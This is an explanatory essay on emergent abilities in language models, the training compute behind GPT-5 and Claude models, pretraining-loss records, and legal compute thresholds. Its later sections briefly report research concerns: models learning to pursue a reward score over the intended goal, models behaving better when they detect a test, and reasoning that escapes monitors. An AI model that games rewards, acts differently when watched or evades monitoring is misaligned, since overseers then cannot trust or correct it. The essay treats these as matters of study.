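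Multiple-choice tests can also make gradual improvement look sudden, even when the answer is a single token. Suppose a question has two options, and the probability a model gives to the correct one rises from 40% to 49% to 51% as the model grows. A test that gives a point whenever the correct option has the higher probability would score the three models 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between that probability and 100%, falls gradually from 0.36 to 0.26 to 0.24.

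Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers, the models seemed to improve suddenly as they got larger. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was gradual. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smaller models got a few answers fully right, more often than by chance.

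Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks where many of the reported jumps had been found. More than 92% of those jumps appeared under two scoring methods, exact match, which requires every character to be right, and an all-or-nothing mark for multiple choice. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. The researchers also produced jumps deliberately in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough score. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer says that bigger models do perform better but that there is no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

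This is strong evidence that researchers had overstated how common jumps are, but the analysis has limits. Only four sizes of GPT-3 were available for the arithmetic tests, very few points for judging whether a curve is smooth. The formula is also rough because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, the digits in a sum aren't independent. One forgotten carry can spoil several of them. The formula also doesn't explain why longer sums are harder. GPT-3's 80% on three-digit addition implies that it got about 94% of individual digits right. At that rate it should have solved three-quarters of the four-digit additions, but it solved a quarter.

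### When only the whole answer counts

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists didn't think this work had fully ruled out emergence. One reply is that all-or-nothing scoring often matches what people need. A bank can't use a balance with only four of its five digits right, and a program with one wrong line may not run. A customer who tries a model that gets each digit right 50% of the time, and later one that does so 95% of the time, will find that the first is useless and the second mostly works, whichever score researchers choose.

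The same arithmetic matters more for models that work as agents. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its tasks. At 99.9% it finishes 90%. In practice an agent can correct some of its mistakes, so the real figures should be higher, but small gains in reliability still make a large difference on long tasks.

Both sides can be right, because Schaeffer and colleagues define an emergent ability by two properties, sharpness and unpredictability. The rise in correct answers is sharp under the score users care about, but it is predictable if someone has measured the chance of getting each digit right and knows how that chance grows with scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already come close to this point when it found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss on the correct answers was improving in small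 models whose scores hadn't yet risen. But the paper could not predict from the loss when the scores would start to rise.

### Predicting scores from loss

Later researchers have tried to make that prediction. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They found that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a certain level, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". They therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. A small model trained on a lot of text can have the same loss as a large one trained on less, so this definition avoids thresholds that depend on size.

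*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes another method, in which researchers give small models extra training on the task so that the ability appears at a smaller scale. They measure how far the extra training moves this threshold, and use that to estimate the threshold for models without it.

These methods don't work reliably across tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed published data and found that scores followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. In the other 61%, some scores get worse as models grow and others fall and then recover, so these cases aren't all jumps. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026) still described reliable prediction of task scores as a challenge.

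*Small-Scale Experiments* draws on an earlier finding that two models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size and design. A researcher can therefore tell from loss that two such models will perform alike without knowing what either will be able to do. Lourie and colleagues also note that better scoring removes some, but not all, of the irregularity in task scores.

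The third step of the argument is therefore about half right, because experience with smaller models lets us predict a larger model's loss well, but often not its score on a particular task.

### Sudden changes within one training run

Some of the irregularity comes from chance. A number called the seed determines a training run's random starting parameters and the order of its text. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models that differed only in size and seed, and tested whether they could add longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly, with few in between. A researcher who picked one seed at each size could draw either a smooth curve or a sudden jump from the same models.

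Developers can usually afford to train each of the largest models only once, so they see the result of just one seed. If one model happened to fall in the low group and the next in the high group, the developer would see a jump even if the share of seeds that succeed had risen only gradually.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when these changes happen in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. In one task, the model sees a sequence of numbers, then most of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next number. All the models with 160 million parameters or more learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier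 on average.

They measured the probability each model gave to the correct number, a continuous score that should remove a false jump, but the jump remained. The probability stayed very low for much of the run and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps later.

The change coincided with new patterns in the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. One head began to attend to the token just before the current one, and another to the place in the earlier sequence that the model had to copy from. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the saved version of the model that could do the task and imposed them on the version saved just before it. The earlier version could then do most of the task. In a separate experiment with artificial data, they gave a model the right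 attention pattern from the start, and it learned smoothly and almost at once.

If an ability depends on parts that form earlier, researchers can watch for those parts. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds and recorded when each developed a head that attends to the previous token. Those times predicted, almost perfectly, the order in which the models would learn to copy repeated sequences. They typically gave 975 steps' notice, about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice. Howe's method works only for abilities whose early signs researchers already know, and so far only in small models.

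Some limits come from the size of the network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers, and presents this as a direct counterexample to Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. But this is one artificial task, and models that write out their reasoning can get around such limits because they go through all their layers again for each token.

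### Three meanings of "a difference in kind"

People who say that large models differ in kind may mean that the models use a different algorithm, that their abilities changed suddenly, or that people have to treat them differently. The evidence is better for some of these claims than for others.

The training algorithm is mostly the same at every size. GPT-3's smallest and largest versions learned by the same prediction and correction steps. But the procedures a model learns can change. The Pythia models that learned to copy from an earlier sequence used a procedure they had lacked earlier in training. This is close to Anderson's idea that new behaviour can arise under unchanged laws. Researchers have shown it clearly in small models and simple tasks, but much less clearly in models the size of GPT-6 Astra.

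More computation can also make a different algorithm worthwhile. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Neural networks as a whole followed this pattern. A count of operations alone therefore can't show whether two systems work in the same way.

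*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some of the sudden jumps in ability, but that sharp differences between seeds and reorganisations inside networks remain. So jumps do occur, though many of the best-known examples were partly products of how the abilities were scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

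The clearest recent jump across many models came with a change of method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and on three of the measures they brought a one-off improvement and then progressed two to three times as fast as other models. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning at the time, and more computation for each answer, so Epoch AI can't say how much each change contributed. These three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

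The best-supported claim is that people have to treat large models differently, and it doesn't depend on sudden jumps in ability. Google's n-gram model could only score sentences, so its developers knew what to test. Users can give a general-purpose model any request they can put into words, and nobody can list all those requests in advance. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* describes the move from single-task to general-purpose models as a change in how people use and think about language models. It adds that some of the results that drove this change, such as GPT-3's record score on TriviaQA, followed smooth, predictable curves.

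The same paper warns that harmful behaviour could appear without anyone training for it, such as unintended deception or hidden weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The dispute over scoring matters for detecting such risks. Suppose a dangerous task has five steps, and testers record only whether a model completes all of them. As the model's success rate on each step rises from 20% to 50% to 80%, its recorded success rate on the whole task would rise from 0.03% to 3% to 33%. The testers might conclude from the first two results that there was little to worry about. If they scored each step separately, they would see the ability growing much earlier.

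## Capable models from smaller runs: GPT-5, Claude and the legal thresholds

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, less than six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search, although OpenAI very likely used fewer operations to train it. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's models with less compute than outsiders assumed.

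Three laws use the number of training operations to decide which AI models need extra oversight. If developers can build a leading model with a fairly small training run, these laws may not cover it.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had previously increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT. Half a step would be a tenfold increase over GPT-4, which puts GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10^26 operations. For GPT-5, a reasonable guess is 5 × 10^25. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, or under 6.3 × 10^25 operations. On these figures, the machine that performs a billion operations per second would need more than 6 billion years to train GPT-4.5 and about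 1.6 billion years to train GPT-5.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI put its effort into post-training, the stages after pretraining, which include reinforcement learning. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found the methods behind reasoning models, which made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining tenfold and still get the same performance. It illustrates the saving with round numbers:

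- Old method: $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, or $202 million.
- New method: $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, or $22 million.

The tenfold figure is rough, because Epoch AI had little data and the saving varies from one benchmark to another.

This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training needs high-quality data, which takes time to collect, and a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive with a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

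The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total computation used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It estimates from projections of OpenAI's spending that the company's research computing cost $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI also expected the saving in compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts with a hundredth of the compute used for pretraining, it catches up after eight months. At that point, tripling post-training compute doubles the total for the run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10^26 operations, is more than four times the rough figure for GPT-4.5.

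### What Anthropic said about Claude

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, posted on 4 December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to the post, most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations each, and many took considerably less. That includes some models that were the most capable available when they came out. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a further clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

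McCandlish's "most" allows for exceptions, and "released" excludes models that Anthropic uses only internally. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov uses 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Fable 5. McCandlish's statement is compatible with both that figure and the earlier outside guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for Mythos 5.

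Willison (2025) quotes an earlier note in which Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. By the end of 2026, most of Anthropic's new models still hadn't passed 10^26 FLOP.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave the reason in an article published the same day. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, reports Kaplan's view that most progress now comes from better algorithms, so total training compute has become a much poorer guide to ability than pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations. He and McCandlish are the first two names on the 2020 scaling laws paper, which did much to persuade the field that computation mattered.

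Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Companies need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. A company can therefore spend heavily on chips even if each of its finished models has a modest training compute total.

### What makes up the difference

Better training methods are a large part of why smaller runs can produce capable models. As noted earlier, Epoch AI estimates that they reduce the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations in a run that ended before March 2023. At that rate of improvement, matching it in December 2026 would take about 3.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly what GPT-3 needed in 2020. This figure is sensitive to the rate, rising to 1.6 × 10^24 at twofold a year and falling to 2.5 × 10^22 at sixfold.

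To measure these gains, Epoch AI combines the trend in models' abilities with their training compute and estimates statistically how much of the improvement came from larger runs. It attributes the rest to better software. If outsiders have overestimated the training compute of the Claude models, an analysis that uses those estimates will attribute too much of the improvement to larger runs and too little to software.

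Better data can also reduce the number of operations needed to train a model, although it may only move them to another model. For example, a developer can have a large model write training text for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should then include the computation used to train the large one. The usual definition excludes it, so the small model's total can leave out most of the computation it benefited from.

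Reinforcement learning accounts for the clearest cases. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that OpenAI's reasoning models are existing base models, which are the product of pretraining, with further training. OpenAI can therefore release several models of very different ability from almost the same pretraining run.

Finally, a model can use more computation when it answers, which is not part of its training compute. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises to 2.1 × 10^15, or 21 times as much.

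Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which allows a more direct test because it gives the pretraining loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques only make use of an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. On this view, loss tracks the underlying progress.

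OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same set of OpenAI code, which it had kept out of training. The loss figures in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心. The third column gives each loss as a probability, converted as in the previous section and assuming natural logarithms. The last column gives the model's score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where published.

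| Model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the true next token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37.2% | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% | – |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 (measured on different data), while their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

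In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 published models and estimated from the data where the lines met. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

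Under the scaling laws in the previous section, the yearly improvement should instead shrink if compute grows at a steady rate. Either OpenAI's training compute rose much faster in 2026, or its methods improved, or both.

Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If loss keeps falling at the new pace of 0.156 a year, a successor to GPT-6.2 Astra would reach 0.70 in less than five months. But METR's second line covers less than a year, so that pace may not continue.

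### Doubts about the acceleration

OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. All of it comes from one company's code, so a model that is good at that kind of code could do better on it than on text in general. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible.

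A change of tokenizer could be one such artefact. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the published losses adjust for this. If the new tokens hold more text on average, each is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model hasn't got worse. That could hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early part of the curve look too flat. It couldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer or test again.

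A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was late to scale up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to increase pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's turning point. OpenAI could then have used chips it had already accumulated for several larger runs in quick succession. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" but doesn't claim to have proved it.

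The loss figures fit gw's account fairly well. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in loss. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, which is about twice the slow rate METR found and a quarter of the fast one. Part of the 2026 acceleration may therefore be progress that would normally have come earlier, in which case the fast rate won't last.

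Anthropic's loss has fallen more smoothly. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Loss fell by 0.020 a year over the first period and 0.043 a year over the second. The acceleration is smaller if we count only released models, ending with Fable 5.2 at 0.237. The two companies' losses come from different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. But if a new discovery had suddenly made pretraining much easier for everyone, Anthropic's curve should have bent more sharply.

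METR also noticed that capability indices show no matching break in early 2026. Techkoll describes a METR note of 5 December that offers a possible reason. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and the indices don't limit output length. OpenAI's earlier progress may have come mostly from better use of those tokens, and its later progress more from pretraining. Capability could then rise steadily while loss stayed flat and later dropped. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports.

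### Three laws that count operations

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use training operations to mark out a class of model.

| Law | Threshold in operations | Time on the billion-per-second machine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | 320 million years | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
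| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | 3.2 billion years | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | 3.2 billion years | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model then counts as posing systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

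Under the Act's introductory text, the EU's count includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data as well as the final pretraining run. This partly answers Epoch AI's question about large models that write training text for small ones, because the computation used to write that text counts. The introductory text is unclear about whether the computation used to train the large model counts too.

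SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer must publish a report when it releases such a model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that has never started a run above the threshold has no duties under the Act, however capable its models are.

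The legislature's original version of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered cheaper models trained on the outputs of a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took roughly 2 × 10^26 operations to train, which would make it a frontier model under SB 53. GPT-5 was the better model for many purposes, but it took only about 5 × 10^25 operations and would fall outside that definition. Both are above the EU's threshold.

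### The case for and against a threshold

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is the best measure currently available for a first filter to find general-purpose models that may need oversight. More training compute tends to make a model more capable, which increases its potential for harm. A developer can calculate the total before training begins, whereas test results come only afterwards. Outsiders can check the total to some extent from the chips used.

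A high threshold also spares small developers without regulators having to examine their models. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, which few universities or start-ups could afford.

Heim and Koessler don't think the count measures risk well enough to determine what a developer must do about it. They want it to trigger notification and closer examination, and any further measures to depend on the results of that examination. They also say regulators should update the thresholds and add other measures over time.

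Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is less favourable to compute thresholds. It argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at a given scale. The evidence on test scores in the previous section supports the second point.

One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta that outperformed Falcon 180B. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters, but Llama 3 8B was trained on more text, about 15 trillion tokens compared with 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, training took 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama 3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so the better model used about a fifth as many. Hooker also points to techniques that improve a model after training or use more computation when it answers. Hooker recommends thresholds that move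 as the field changes, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

Anthropic's disclosure strengthens Hooker's case. In 2024 the examples were mostly of good small models outperforming poor large ones, well below any legal threshold. Now a leading developer says that some of the most capable models took no more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American laws, so they aren't frontier models in the legal sense.

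This is consistent with Heim and Koessler's expectation that thresholds would need revision. Since June 2026 Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations, according to 机器之心. But if methods keep improving threefold a year, a tenfold reduction would make up for only about two years of progress. A model that needed 10^26 operations when the threshold changed would need only about 10^25 two years later.

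How the threshold should change also depends on the law's purpose. Legislators would have to lower it each year to keep covering every model above a fixed level of ability, but they might have to raise it to cover only the few most advanced models, since the largest runs keep growing. No single threshold separates the most advanced models from the rest, because GPT-6 Astra is at an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 and some leading Claude models are below 10^26. The EU's power to designate smaller models helps, as do laws with criteria for the developer as well as the model.

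International agreements that rely on monitoring chips face a harder problem. backslashN discusses a proposal called Plan A, which would publish advances in training methods on the assumption that governments could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation, or 8,000 for a year. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Smaller clusters are easier to hide, and another commenter concludes that a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long as its designers assumed.

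Nesov is less worried, because the danger depends on what a hidden run could produce. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods discovered in 2026 made training three times as efficient, matching its abilities would still take 10^26 operations.

### Limiting loss instead

Pachocki instead proposed that AI companies agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not go beyond a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A loss limit would reflect improvements in algorithms and data, which an operation count does not measure. thezvi quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers loss much better than compute alone for setting limits, because so much of the recent speed-up seems to come from efficiency.

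According to 机器之心's account of the proposal, loss has other advantages. It summarises broad ability in one number, and models don't reach the top of the scale as they do on ordinary benchmarks. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, early enough to act on a warning about abilities that no test has yet detected.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

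First, it leaves out what happens after pretraining. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

Second, developers could make the loss look worse at almost no cost. They could change how training winds down, or train the model on a goal other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this wouldn't hurt sales. To get a lower score on a capability index, a company would have to weaken its product or lie about the results.

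*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also considers loss easy to manipulate. It notes that someone could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in 400 contains a Z, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of one in a billion. The loss on each is 20.7, which raises the average loss by about 0.05. That is almost twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, yet most users would barely notice the change.

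Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a related warning from Anthropic that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Heavy reinforcement learning also has risks. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended goal.

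Anthropic gave some evidence for this concern from four models that went through post-training at about the same time. An automated audit scored them for misaligned behaviour, and the models built on larger base models had lower (better) scores. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of test awareness, which may have improved its behaviour.

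Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading the models' written reasoning. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which would leave less for a monitor to read. This is a serious argument for OpenAI's side. Kaplan accepts it, but expects the monitoring models to improve as well, and considers unrestricted reinforcement learning the greater risk.

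A loss limit would also be hard to write into law. Each company measures loss on its own data, so comparing OpenAI's 0.761 with Anthropic's 0.237 doesn't show which model predicts text better. A common test would need data that every developer had kept out of training, and some way to compare models with different tokenizers. The main practical advantage of counting operations is still that an operation is the same at every company.

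Pachocki recognises several of these difficulties, including comparisons between companies and progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit would be good but weaker than other ways to slow development, and that it could be part of a larger set of rules. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability index applied after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results, including those for models never released to the public.
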